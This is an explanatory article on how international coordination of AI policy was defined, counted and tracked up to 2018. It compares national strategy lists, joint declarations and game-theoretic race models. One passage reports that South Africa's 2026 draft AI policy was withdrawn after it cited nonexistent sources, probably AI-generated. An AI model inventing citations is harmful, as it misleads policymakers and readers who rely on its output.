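# How international coordination on AI policy was tracked, and what it had achieved by 2018

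## Why governments sought to coordinate AI policy

Governments coordinate internationally on AI policy when they adjust their own policies on artificial intelligence (AI) to those of other governments. AI means software that does work once thought to need human intelligence, such as recognising faces, translating text or steering a car. Governments had paid for AI research for decades, but few had a policy specifically on AI before 2016. By the end of 2018, about two dozen had published a strategy or begun to write one, several groups of countries had issued joint statements, and diplomats in Geneva were discussing a ban on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In *Governing AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, Creighton (2018) considered the national efforts notable but saw no international framework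 yet.

### The terms

People who work on AI use "policy", "governance" and "regulation" loosely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2018 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Jessica Cussins and Allan Dafoe tried to distinguish the terms. Cussins worked on AI policy at the institute, and Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Policy is what a government or company deliberately decides and carries out, such as France's AI strategy or a ministry's standard for the AI systems it buys. Governance includes policy and everything else that shapes how people build and use AI, such as public opinion and industry norms. It can happen without a government rule, as when Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a US military project, and the company responded with a set of AI principles. Regulation is the small part of governance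 in which a government deliberately tries to shape how markets or people behave. Cussins's example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in 2018.

*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984), a study of the world economy, borrowed Charles Lindblom's definition of coordination, under which decisions are coordinated when their makers have adjusted them to avoid, reduce or outweigh the harm that one decision does to another. This does not require a bargain, since one government may move its policy towards another's on its own. But an exchange of views that changes no policy is not coordination. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a clear case, because each state would give up a weapon on the understanding that the others did too.

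Keohane used "cooperation" only for successful coordination, when each government finds that the others' actual policies help it towards its own aims. Diplomats use the word more loosely. In April 2018, twenty-five European countries signed a Declaration of Cooperation on AI, promising to work together on research and on the social, security and legal questions around AI. Whether that became cooperation in Keohane's sense depended on what they did next. Keohane also distinguished both terms from "harmony", in which one country's policy happens to help another without either adjusting. For example, a government that pays for AI research and lets its scientists publish the results helps foreign laboratories without coordinating with anyone. Similar national AI strategies may therefore not be a sign of coordination, because governments can arrive at the same ideas independently.

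Harmonisation goes further and makes the rules themselves the same. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules affect markets elsewhere, treats the GDPR as a fully harmonised law. It classes the EU's draft AI Act of 2021 as "maximum harmonisation", which means that no member state's law may go beyond the common rules. Governments can also coordinate without harmonising. *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, from the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy states, describes methods ranging from exchanging information (not yet coordination in the sense used here) to harmonising rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination on AI does not require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps between countries' rules.

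Joint texts also differ in legal weight. A binding agreement is a treaty or law that creates legal duties for those who join it or fall under it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty has to meet four conditions: the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. A declaration, in the sense that fits the AI texts of 2018, is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. Governments often choose the word to signal that they don't intend to be bound. But a title doesn't determine whether a text is binding, so a reader has to look for what the parties intended. The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China made in 1984, was a treaty.

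Non-binding declarations are a form of soft law, which also includes principles and standards that guide conduct without legal force. Most rules for AI began as soft law. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes a database at Arizona State University, counts 634 soft-law programmes on AI up to the end of 2019. More than 94 per cent of them date from 2015 or later, and governments started about a third. Soft law appeals to states because they can agree quickly and change their minds. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the UN's International Law Commission, found that some states insisted that flexibility and informality were the core value of such texts. Soft law can also be a first step. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda, observed that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between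 a few countries, and finally leads to institutions with staff who resolve unclear cases and check compliance.

### Side effects that cross borders

The case for coordinating rests on the economic idea of an externality, an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. Pollution is the usual example. The people who make the decision have little reason to consider the harm to others, so they cause too much of it. A government can correct this with a tax or a rule if its authority extends as far as the harm does.

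In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Dafoe drew from this the rule of thumb that policy should be made at the level where the side effects fall. If they stay within a town, the town should decide, because its rule will suit its residents and other towns can see how it turns out. If they spread across a country, the country needs a national policy. If they cross its borders, the government has to negotiate with its neighbours until their policies converge. To Dafoe, most of AI's externalities seemed international.

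The argument rests mostly on that last claim, which Dafoe offered as a judgement, without a count. A single use of AI can also raise problems that are only partly local, as self-driving cars do. The main externality, according to Dafoe (2022), is the effect of driving software on other people on the road, and the existing traffic safety agencies look like the natural regulators. But an attacker might take over a whole fleet at once, and manufacturers would gain from rules that let them sell the same car in several countries.

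When a company builds a system in one country and customers use it in many, the people it harms may live under a government with no power over the company. If a government tightens its rules alone, firms may move to a country with laxer ones, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both problems as reasons for coordination. The gravest dangers in Dafoe's agenda, including war between great powers and AI systems at odds with human values, are also externalities, and they would harm later generations as well as foreigners. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) builds on the same principle and adds that voluntary, case-by-case arrangements are a poor substitute for consistent national and international frameworks.

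Governments also had a financial reason to coordinate. Where rules differ needlessly, a trader has to find out what each country requires, alter the product and prove to each authority that it complies. Coordination can save regulators money too. The OECD estimates that its members' acceptance of one another's chemical safety data saves more than €309 million a year, and calls this a rare case in which anyone has measured the costs and benefits of regulatory cooperation.

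### The race

Dafoe also argued that competition gives researchers, companies and countries a reason to give up some privacy or safety where it slows their work. Each may believe that it will lose something important, perhaps a market or a military advantage, unless it moves fast. Everyone might be better off at a slower pace, but whoever slows down alone falls behind. Slides by Dafoe quote Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who shared this worry, on a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety.

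In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B each expect 10 points of benefit from AI, and each chooses a careful pace or a fast one. If only one goes fast, it gains 4 points from its lead and the other loses 4. Each fast programme also does 2 points of harm to each country through accidents and lost privacy.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
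| **A is fast** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If country B is careful, country A gets 12 points by going fast and 10 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 6 by going fast and 4 by being careful. Going fast therefore gains A 2 points whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 6, when both could have had 10 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because each country gains more from the lead (4 points) than it loses from the harm its own haste does at home (2 points), and ignores the harm its haste does abroad. If the lead were worth only 1 point, a country going fast against a careful rival would get 9 instead of 10, and neither country would race.

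An agreement helps if it changes these payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a treaty under which whoever goes fast loses 3 points. Going fast now earns 9 points against a careful partner and 3 against a fast one, while being careful earns 10 and 4, so both choose to be careful. Any penalty above 2 points would have the same effect. A declaration without a penalty doesn't change either side's choice unless the embarrassment of breaking it outweighs the 2 points gained by going fast. Either deterrent works only if someone notices the breach. Dafoe conjectured that cooperation is more likely when outsiders can check compliance easily and quickly, and when a country loses little if its partner cheats. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on both counts, but could look better on the shared interest in a deal if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence.

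Some papers dispute or refine the dilemma as a description of real rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a matrix of this kind for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and then disputes it. The paper argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than racers suppose, so the lead in the example would be worth less than 4, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment instead of once, and under some conditions they can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest, without government involvement. This is easier when the hazard is greater or the firms are more patient, but racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. For states, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also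 takes into account how hostile the two sides are to each other.

Some evidence comes from people as well as from models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the game would end. Participants who fell behind turned to the unsafe option, while the data did not support any difference in behaviour between the higher and lower levels of risk. An idealised game is very different from government decision-making. Still, if governments behave at all like these players, warning them about the dangers of the race may do less to encourage safe development than assuring them that they are not falling behind.

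### The price of a common rule

Dafoe acknowledged that coordination has drawbacks. A town that adopts a bad AI rule harms itself, but its neighbours can learn from the mistake. When many countries adopt the same bad rule, the harm is far greater and there is no other rule to compare it with. Mistakes are likely because lawmakers write rules for the technology they know, which may have changed by the time the rules take effect.

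The OECD adds that a shared rule may differ from the one that would suit a country best, that it is rigid, and that governments see it as a loss of sovereignty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that negotiations can also take a long time. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) accepts that a central body makes coordination easier but warns that it could suppress the arrangements that smaller bodies work out among themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls top-down uniformity naive at best, since governments will fit AI rules to their own priorities, as they already do in finance and health care. But it acknowledges that differing rules favour large firms, which can afford to build a different system for each legal environment.

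Most of these arguments count much more against harmonisation than against coordination. Countries can keep different privacy laws and still agree on how to test a system before it is sold, or agree not to field a particular weapon. The argument for letting countries experiment with different rules holds only if each country bears the results of its own experiment. When a state tries lax rules on a product sold worldwide, people in other countries bear the results too.

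### Main events, 2016 to 2018

- **October 2016:** The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **December 2016:** Parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons.
- **March 2017:** Canada announced money for a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy.
- **June 2017:** A German ethics commission issued guidelines for automated driving.
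- **July 2017:** China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **October 2017:** The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI.
- **November 2017:** The UN expert group on autonomous weapons met for the first time.
- **March 2018:** France presented its strategy, AI for Humanity.
- **April 2018:** Twenty-five European countries signed the Declaration of Cooperation on AI.
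- **May 2018:** The GDPR took effect, and Nordic and Baltic ministers issued a joint declaration on AI.
- **June 2018:** The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of AI.
- **August 2018:** President Trump signed a defence act that created a national security commission on AI, and the weapons talks resumed in Geneva.
- **November 2018:** Germany adopted a national AI strategy.
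- **December 2018:** Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, and the European Commission published a Coordinated Plan on AI.

The end of 2018 is a fair point at which to assess international coordination, because the first joint texts existed by then and their signatories had had some months to act on them. The better-known instruments came later. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* records that the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU passed its AI Act the same year. Other negotiators produced these instruments, so they don't count as achievements by 2018. Later events are still good evidence of whether governments kept the promises they had made by 31 December 2018.

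## Deciding what counts as a national AI strategy

According to one list, 13 governments had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2018, but according to another, 18 had already done so a month earlier. The compilers mostly agreed on which documents existed but disagreed about whether to count drafts, budget items and digital plans that cover AI among other topics, so the totals mean little without each list's criteria.

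### An early list

On 28 June 2018, Tim Dutton, an AI policy researcher in Canada, published a list of national AI strategies on the blogging site Medium and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. By late July, *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) had entries on 26 governments or groups of governments and listed 17 of them as having released strategies. The other nine, including Germany, Kenya and the United States, were still preparing a strategy or had only separate policies, so the overview should not be cited as counting 26 national strategies.

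Dutton's list also grew faster than the number of strategies. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *An Overview of National AI Strategies* preserves an earlier opening that listed only 12. On 13 July Dutton added Italy, Mexico, Sweden, Taiwan and the Nordic-Baltic region, all of which had published their documents by the end of June. The rise from 12 to 17 reflected his discovery of existing documents, and any new tracker will show a similar jump while the person keeping it catches up.

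Dutton gave no definition in the overview beyond saying that the strategies "promote the use and development of AI". That was loose enough to include the Nordic-Baltic entry, a declaration by ministers, so Denmark, Finland and Sweden counted twice, once for their own plans and once as signatories.

### CIFAR's definition

Later in 2018 Dutton wrote a stricter survey for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The Canadian government had chosen CIFAR to run its AI strategy, so the institute had a stake in the survey's finding that Canada's strategy was the first. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) defined an AI strategy as a set of coordinated government policies with a clear objective of maximizing the benefits and minimizing the costs of AI for the economy and society. "Coordinated" here refers to policies within one government, so a country can meet the definition without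 the coordination between governments that the joint statements of 2018 promised.

The definition excluded several countries that were active in AI:

- **The United States and Russia** had AI policies but no overall plan. The US government, for example, paid for research and worked to remove regulatory barriers.
- **Brazil and the Czech Republic** had broader digital or innovation strategies that included AI without focusing on it.
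- **Nigeria** had announced a national agency for robotics and AI, which was a single initiative.

The definition of a national AI strategy also determined which country had the first one. South Korea promised 1 trillion won for AI research in 2016, two days after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In May of that year China published a three-year AI plan, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* records. CIFAR nevertheless counts Canada's strategy, announced in March 2017, as the first. Leaving out South Korea's promise is easy to defend because it was a sum of money, but leaving out China's plan is harder to defend because four government bodies had drawn it up together.

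Dutton counted 17 strategies in the overview and 18 in the CIFAR report. He dropped the Nordic-Baltic declaration and added Australia and Germany. Neither country had published anything new, but he now classified their existing documents as strategies. In the overview, he had described Australia's A$29.9 million AI budget and the German cabinet's July 2018 paper, and had concluded that neither country had a strategy yet.

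Dutton didn't always apply the new rule strictly either. Denmark's *Strategy for Denmark's Digital Growth* covered AI, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet). Dutton kept it on the list, although Brazil's digital strategy had failed the rule for being too broad.

### Sorting by money

Dutton then divided the 18 strategies by whether they came with funding when the government first announced them. *L'ère de l'IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2018), the French edition, lists nine that had specific policies and funding: Australia, Canada, Denmark, the European Commission, France, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The other nine were guiding documents, which set objectives but had no funding at that point: China, Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

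Judging every strategy by its first announcement treats early and late ones alike. Otherwise, Canada would have had 20 months to add programmes to its strategy and Germany only four. The drawback is that readers may take "guiding document" to mean that nothing happened. By November 2018, five of the nine governments had begun to carry out their plans, and Italy had partly begun. China, whose plan counts as unfunded, had since announced a US$2 billion AI industrial park, which was worth more than any of the funded strategies.

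The sums in the funded group are also hard to compare because they come from different sources and cover different periods. They run from US$21.6 million in Australia to US$1.95 billion in South Korea, but Britain's £950 million includes money from universities and companies, while Singapore's figure covers five years and Taiwan's four. Dutton and colleagues listed the EU's €1.5 billion as a yearly amount to be reached by the end of 2020, but the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives it as the total for 2018 to 2020.

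### Eight policy areas and a heat map

To compare priorities, Dutton sorted the contents of each strategy into eight areas of policy:

1. Scientific research, such as new institutes or larger grants.
2. AI talent, meaning the training and recruitment of specialists.
3. Skills and the future of work, for pupils and the wider workforce.
4. Industrialisation, or getting companies to adopt AI.
5. Ethical standards, including bodies to write them.
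6. Data and digital infrastructure.
7. AI in government services.
8. Inclusion and social well-being.

He then drew a heat map with a row for each strategy and a column for each area. The darker the square, the more money and attention the strategy gave that area compared with the other seven areas. The shades rank priorities only within a strategy, and Dutton warned readers not to compare them between countries.

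Suppose, for example, that Country A has a $100 million strategy and spends $70 million, or 70 per cent, on research, so its research square is dark. Country B has a $2 billion strategy and spends $300 million, or 15 per cent, on research, so its square is pale, even though it spends more than four times as much on research as A. The problem is worse for guiding documents, which had no budget to divide, so their shade had to be based on the text alone.

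The map also records only what each government put in its strategy document. Canada's row shows a strategy devoted almost entirely to research and talent. Dutton had explained in the overview that the Canadian government had policies on other matters, such as skills and data, but kept them outside the AI strategy. A government that gathered all its programmes into one document would look more comprehensive than Canada even if it did no more.

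Industrialisation was the top priority in 8 of the 18 strategies and research in 7. Research was among the top three priorities in 16 and industrialisation in 13. Five strategies touched on all eight areas, while seven touched on four or fewer. Inclusion received the least emphasis, followed by the future of work.

Industrialisation's lead over research depends on the doubtful cases. Dutton counted Australia's and Denmark's strategies among those that chiefly aimed to get companies to use AI. If he had excluded Australia's for being a budget item and Denmark's for being a broader digital plan, industrialisation would have come first in six strategies and research in seven. It is safer to say that one or the other came first in 15 of the 18. A strategy could also cover every area without committing a government to much, since at least three of the five that did so, those of China, Germany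 and India, were guiding documents.

Dutton's main conclusion was that nearly all the strategies were unique, with only Australia and Singapore sharing similar priorities. This is weaker evidence of national differences than it seems. If strategies could only include or omit each of the eight areas, there would be 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. Eighteen strategies make 153 pairs, so if every pattern were equally likely, we would expect about 0.6 matching pairs (153/256). Strategies written at random would therefore have looked nearly as distinctive, and accounting for degrees of emphasis makes a match even less likely.

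CIFAR changed its method for the second edition, *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), which scored each strategy from 0 to 5 on how specific it was in each area. A strategy that only acknowledged an area scored 1, broad goals scored 2 or 3, and concrete measures, perhaps with funding, scored 4 or 5. The scale means the same thing for every country, so it allows rough comparisons that the heat map did not. But the scores still measure only what governments wrote, and Kung listed how far they had followed through as an open question.

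### Six countries on three lists

The table compares how Dutton's overview, his CIFAR report and the European Commission's plan of 7 December 2018 classified the same six countries.

| Country | Dutton, overview, July 2018 | Dutton, CIFAR report, November 2018 | European Commission, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denmark** | Strategy released | Funded strategy | AI included in a broader digital strategy; AI strategy also in preparation |
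| **Finland** | Strategy released | Guiding document, under way | Strategy in place |
| **Sweden** | Strategy released | Guiding document, under way | Strategy in place |
| **Germany** | Strategy due in December | Guiding document, not under way; strategy also in preparation | Strategy in place; strategy also in preparation |
| **Mexico** | Strategy released, status unclear | Guiding document, not under way | Not covered |
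| **United States** | No coordinated strategy | No coordinated strategy | Not covered |

The Commission's classification of Denmark fits CIFAR's definition better than CIFAR's own classification does. The Danish plan of January 2018 provided 75 million kroner for that year and 125 million a year until 2025, about 950 million in all. Denmark's first strategy specifically on AI, published in March 2019, set aside 60 million kroner for 2019 to 2027, according to Kung. Most of the money that CIFAR recorded for Denmark was therefore probably meant for other digital projects.

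In May 2017 a Finnish minister appointed a steering group to work out how the country could lead in applying AI. Its first interim report made eight recommendations, and the government began adopting some of them before the group had finished. Dutton counted the interim report first as a strategy and later as a guiding document, while the Commission considered a strategy to be in place. In 2019 the OECD still listed Finland among the countries developing one, and Kung dates the finished strategy to June 2019. A compiler can defend any of these answers, but has to count strategies from the same stage in every country.

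Sweden's government published a national approach to AI in May 2018 that set priorities without announcing specific policies. The CIFAR and Commission lists hardly disagree about Sweden, but only CIFAR's had a separate category for such a text.

**Germany** was hard to classify because of timing. In July, the cabinet set out the goals of a strategy that the government planned to present in early December and adopted in November. CIFAR's report, published on 6 December with information from November, still described the strategy as forthcoming. A day later, the Commission acknowledged that the strategy existed but also listed Germany among the countries still developing one, apparently because nobody had removed an old entry. CIFAR also listed Germany twice, but did so deliberately, because a country could have a guiding document while still writing a full strategy.

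Mexico's document was largely foreign work. The British embassy commissioned it, a British government fund paid for it, and the consultancies Oxford Insights and C Minds wrote it with the Mexican government. Dutton judged that a government announcement in March 2018 had made it official policy. An election followed, and by late July he could not tell whether the next president would act on it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes Mexico's strategy as still under development. When outsiders write a strategy, anyone compiling a list of national strategies should at least check whether the government adopted it and whether the next government kept it.

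Both of Dutton's lists leave out the **United States** because its policies were uncoordinated. *In Pursuit of Autonomy* (Saran, Natarajan and Srikumar, 2018), a study for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, did include the country among twelve national strategies, based on a White House policy document. The American AI Initiative of February 2019 then put the country on most lists, though it came without funding. Even without a coordinated strategy, the US government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone, more than eleven times what Canada's strategy provided over five years.

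The OECD disagreed with CIFAR about more than these six. It treated the AI policies of Japan and South Korea, like Denmark's, as parts of broader plans, and regarded Australia and Italy, like Finland, as still writing their strategies. That removes six of CIFAR's 18, three funded strategies and three guiding documents.

### Later counts

By January 2020, Kung counted 28 published strategies, from 27 countries and the EU, with another 18 countries preparing one. The published total is ten more than the 18 in CIFAR's first edition, but Kung also reports that 16 strategies had been published since that edition, which would bring the total to 34, not 28.

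The difference comes from a stricter rule. Kung did not count interim reports or consultation drafts, and so reclassified six of the original 18 strategies, those of Australia, Denmark, the EU, Finland, Germany and Italy. Under this 2020 rule, the number of strategies rose from 12 to 28 in just over a year. Four of the 16 new strategies were final texts from governments on the original list (Denmark, the EU, Finland and Germany). Australia and Italy were still preparing theirs.

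Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) counted 32 published strategies and 22 in preparation by December 2020. It defined a strategy as a policy document that aims to support AI development while maximising its benefits for society, and it also excluded broader digital plans. Its list includes all of Kung's 28 except Denmark, plus Colombia, Hungary, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Spain. Denmark's omission looks like an oversight, because the same chapter mentions what the Danish strategy says about human rights.

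These lists also differ on how many strategies existed by the end of 2018. Stanford HAI dates 13 of its 32 strategies to 2017 or 2018. Unlike CIFAR in 2018, it dates Singapore's and South Korea's strategies to 2019, when both governments issued newer documents, and it leaves out Australia, Denmark and Italy. Kung's rule gives 14, made up of the 12 kept from the first edition, Germany's strategy of November 2018 and the EU's plan of December 2018. One could say that 13 to 18 governments had a strategy by then, depending on how one treats drafts and broader plans.

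Looser rules produce a much higher total. *50 National AI Strategies* (2020), by the market research firm HolonIQ, includes a plan that Argentina was still drafting. The counts of 28 and 50 from the same year differ because the compilers used different rules, so together they don't show a trend.

The OECD's larger numbers count AI policies of many kinds, not just national strategies. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) reports that the OECD's database held over 620 national AI policies from more than 60 countries and the EU in 2021. By March 2025 the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) had grown to over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. The OECD now describes the collection as covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. An entry may be a national strategy, a set of guidelines for civil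 servants or an AI accounting tool, so one country can have dozens. A country needs only one policy of any kind to appear, so the number of jurisdictions does not show how many have a national strategy.

*Strategising AI at the National Level*, an undated article from Singapore's Civil Service College, puts the number of countries with national AI strategies at more than 60. The 2026 AI Index maps strategies by year but gives no total. It reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, and warns that its data show "policy intent rather than actual progress".

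### Many plans at once

Dutton observed that governments around the world had never before released national plans for the same technology at almost the same time. This timing has simpler explanations than the beginning of international coordination. The governments may have reacted to the same events, as South Korea did to AlphaGo's victory. Some had outside help, as Mexico did from Britain. They also watched their rivals, and Dutton opens his overview by announcing a race to lead the world in AI.

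Rivalry can make strategies look alike. Canada, China, France, Germany and Taiwan all planned to attract AI specialists from abroad, which appears on a heat map as a shared emphasis on talent. But experienced researchers were scarce, and one who moved to Montreal was unavailable to employers in Paris or Beijing. With coordination, the five governments might have agreed to train more people together, or not to outbid one another. Separate recruitment programmes are closer to the race that Dafoe described, and all five governments may end up paying more.

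Finding coordination requires reading the documents for policies that one government adopted or changed because of another's. Germany's July paper, for instance, proposed joint research with France. Such a proposal does not increase the number of strategies, and a plan written in complete isolation counts equally.

Europe is the only place where the number of national strategies may partly reflect coordination. The European Commission encouraged all member states to have a strategy, or to add AI to an existing one, by mid-2019, and nine of them published AI strategies between February and November of that year. But the Commission's plan had named four of the nine (the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Portugal) as already working on a strategy, and Malta had set up a task force the month before the plan appeared. Kung suggested that the EU's example may have made the new European strategies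 more comprehensive.

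## Recording joint efforts and keeping the record current

Joint efforts are harder to separate into entries than national strategies, which can be listed with one row per country. Two governments may announce a plan that others later adopt under a different name, and diplomats may meet for years without agreeing on a treaty. Before counting such efforts, a compiler has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

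### The Future of Life Institute's resource

In August 2018 the Future of Life Institute was offering readers a Global AI Policy resource that covered both national and joint efforts. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, credits Jessica Cussins with compiling it. It had three parts:

- a map of strategies from 27 countries and 6 international initiatives;
- a guide to 14 policy challenges, such as surveillance and unemployment caused by automation, with links to relevant principles and recommendations;
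- reading lists in seven categories, with dozens of papers, reports and articles.

Cussins intended the guide for policymakers who wanted to know how people in the field would tackle a problem. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she called the map "more of an empirical exercise" that showed how governments and institutions were approaching AI. She hoped it would encourage them to be open and work together.

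She also said that in most cases there were no "concrete policies on the ground yet", only strategies and frameworks. An entry on the map therefore usually meant only that a government had written about AI. Dutton had found just 17 published strategies in late July, so unless Cussins used a much looser definition, some of the 27 countries on the map had not finished one.

Only two of the six international initiatives are certain. On the podcast, Cussins named the European Declaration of Cooperation and the G7's Charlevoix Common Vision. The other four could be the Nordic-Baltic declaration, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the EU's own strategy, and a joint undertaking on AI that France and Canada announced before the G7 summit, but there were other candidates. For example, Japan's communications minister had proposed eight principles for AI to other G7 ministers in 2016, according to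 *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*, a running record by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Cussins could also have combined the two European efforts in one entry.

The uncertainty comes partly from how the institute published the list. Cussins described it as a living document, and each update to such a page overwrites the previous version unless someone saves dated copies. CIFAR issued its survey in dated editions, so anyone can still check what it counted in 2018.

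### Statements by private groups

Several of the best-known texts on AI came from people who did not represent governments. The Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Human rights groups launched the Toronto Declaration, on discrimination by machine-learning systems, in May 2018. The University of Montreal led the work on the Montreal Declaration, whose final version appeared that December. Although two of the three are called declarations, none is coordination between governments.

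The best reason to record them anyway is that public bodies sometimes adopt them. On 30 August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles, with a unanimous vote in the state senate. But the resolution only expresses an opinion, and it came from one US state. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. The endorsement belongs in a note on the Asilomar principles rather than in a count of international initiatives.

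The institute also had a conflict of interest, since it had written one of the texts that a tracker might include. Listing private statements separately reduces this problem, because adding one's own work then doesn't raise the number of joint efforts by governments. The OECD made such a list of guidelines "developed by stakeholders" and included Asilomar, but some of the other entries are odd choices, such as the technical research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a draft of a professional code of ethics.

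### One initiative under several names

The Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and outside experts together on joint projects, is easy to count more than once. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* reports that the G7 agreed to establish it in 2018. CAIDP traces it to the undertaking by France and Canada before that year's summit. In December 2018 the two countries announced plans for an international panel on AI, which later became the partnership. Someone working from headlines could record the undertaking, the G7 initiative, the panel and the partnership as four efforts. The confusion is understandable because Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, so the two governments were acting both on their own and through the G7.

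A compiler can avoid this by giving the initiative one entry that lists its former names and dated steps, including when more governments join. A new entry makes sense when a different group of governments adopts its own text. By this rule, Japan's 2016 proposal and the principles that the OECD and the G20 later adopted need separate entries, because different governments backed each. The entries should refer to one another, since CAIDP describes the principles as very similar and a reader might otherwise take them for three independent agreements.

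*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, groups joint efforts by organisation instead. Under the Nordic Council of Ministers, for example, it lists the Nordic-Baltic declaration of 2018, a vision for AI from 2024 and a Nordic-Baltic AI centre from 2025. This keeps related work together, but the number of items depends on how finely each organisation divides its work. The report also lists the AI Policy Observatory among the OECD's initiatives. The observatory is a policy tracker, so including it can raise the count without any government changing its policy.

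Countries that sign a regional text raise a similar problem. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) lists the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic region in a separate column from countries, which avoids the double counting in Dutton's overview.

### Recording status

A joint effort can be a proposal, a negotiation, an announced plan, a signed text or a working body, or it may have ended. A compiler should record which of these applies, with the date and the evidence. The table does this for five efforts as they stood on 31 December 2018.

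| Effort | Governments | Status | Steps to note in the same entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks on autonomous weapons** | Parties to a UN weapons convention | Under discussion | Expert group set up in December 2016; first meeting in November 2017 |
| **Declaration of Cooperation on AI** | 25 European countries in April 2018 | Signed | European Commission's Coordinated Plan, December 2018 |
| **Nordic-Baltic declaration** | Nordic and Baltic ministers | Issued | Joint declaration, May 2018 |
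| **Charlevoix Common Vision** | The G7 | Adopted | Summit in June 2018 |
| **International panel on AI** | Canada and France | Announced | Joint undertaking before the G7 summit |

"Signed", "issued" and "adopted" describe the text but don't show whether any government acted on it. A compiler should record government action in a separate column, and only from evidence of what governments did. An empty cell there is ambiguous, so it helps to write "not checked" or "checked, nothing found", with the date of the check.

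Status can also go backwards. In 2026 South Africa published its first draft national AI policy, then withdrew it because reviewers found it cited nonexistent sources. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, thought AI had probably generated them. A compiler who recorded the draft when it appeared and never checked again would still list South Africa's policy as out for discussion. A joint effort can also go backwards when a signatory leaves or a new government loses interest.

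### From reading to machine sorting

The Future of Life Institute stopped comparing policies by hand and turned to a tool built by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting and consulting firm. Yelizarova (2022), in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, explained that the manual work took too long because governments were publishing more and more documents, some of them hundreds of pages long.

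The tool uses topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. For example, if "university", "doctoral" and "grant" often appear in the same paragraphs, the program may group them into an unnamed cluster. Staff at PwC and the institute then check the clusters and agree on names such as "research". The program can link each topic to particular paragraphs, so a reader can quickly find the relevant part of a long document. Yelizarova recommended the tool for a first look before a proper reading.

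Such a tool is much less useful for finding coordination, because a paragraph that praises international cooperation may use many of the same words as one that promises money for a shared laboratory, even though only the promise commits anyone to much. Human readers can also miss this difference if their categories are too broad. *Policy Convergence and Divergence*, for instance, has a code for strategies that mention international cooperation, and a mention may be only a polite sentence.

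The tool could also process only English text. Yelizarova asked readers to send translations, so coverage depends on volunteers. Bulgaria, Colombia and Côte d'Ivoire are among the countries whose strategies are in other languages.

*Global AI Policy* (Yelizarova, 2022) presented the resulting dashboard, which displayed government documents by country, year and topic. The institute had downloaded the documents from the OECD's database in February 2022 and published the page on 16 December, so the collection was already ten months old. Yelizarova warned that a country without a bubble on the map might well have AI policies that the OECD's database lacked. Other maps of this kind may have similar gaps, depending on their sources.

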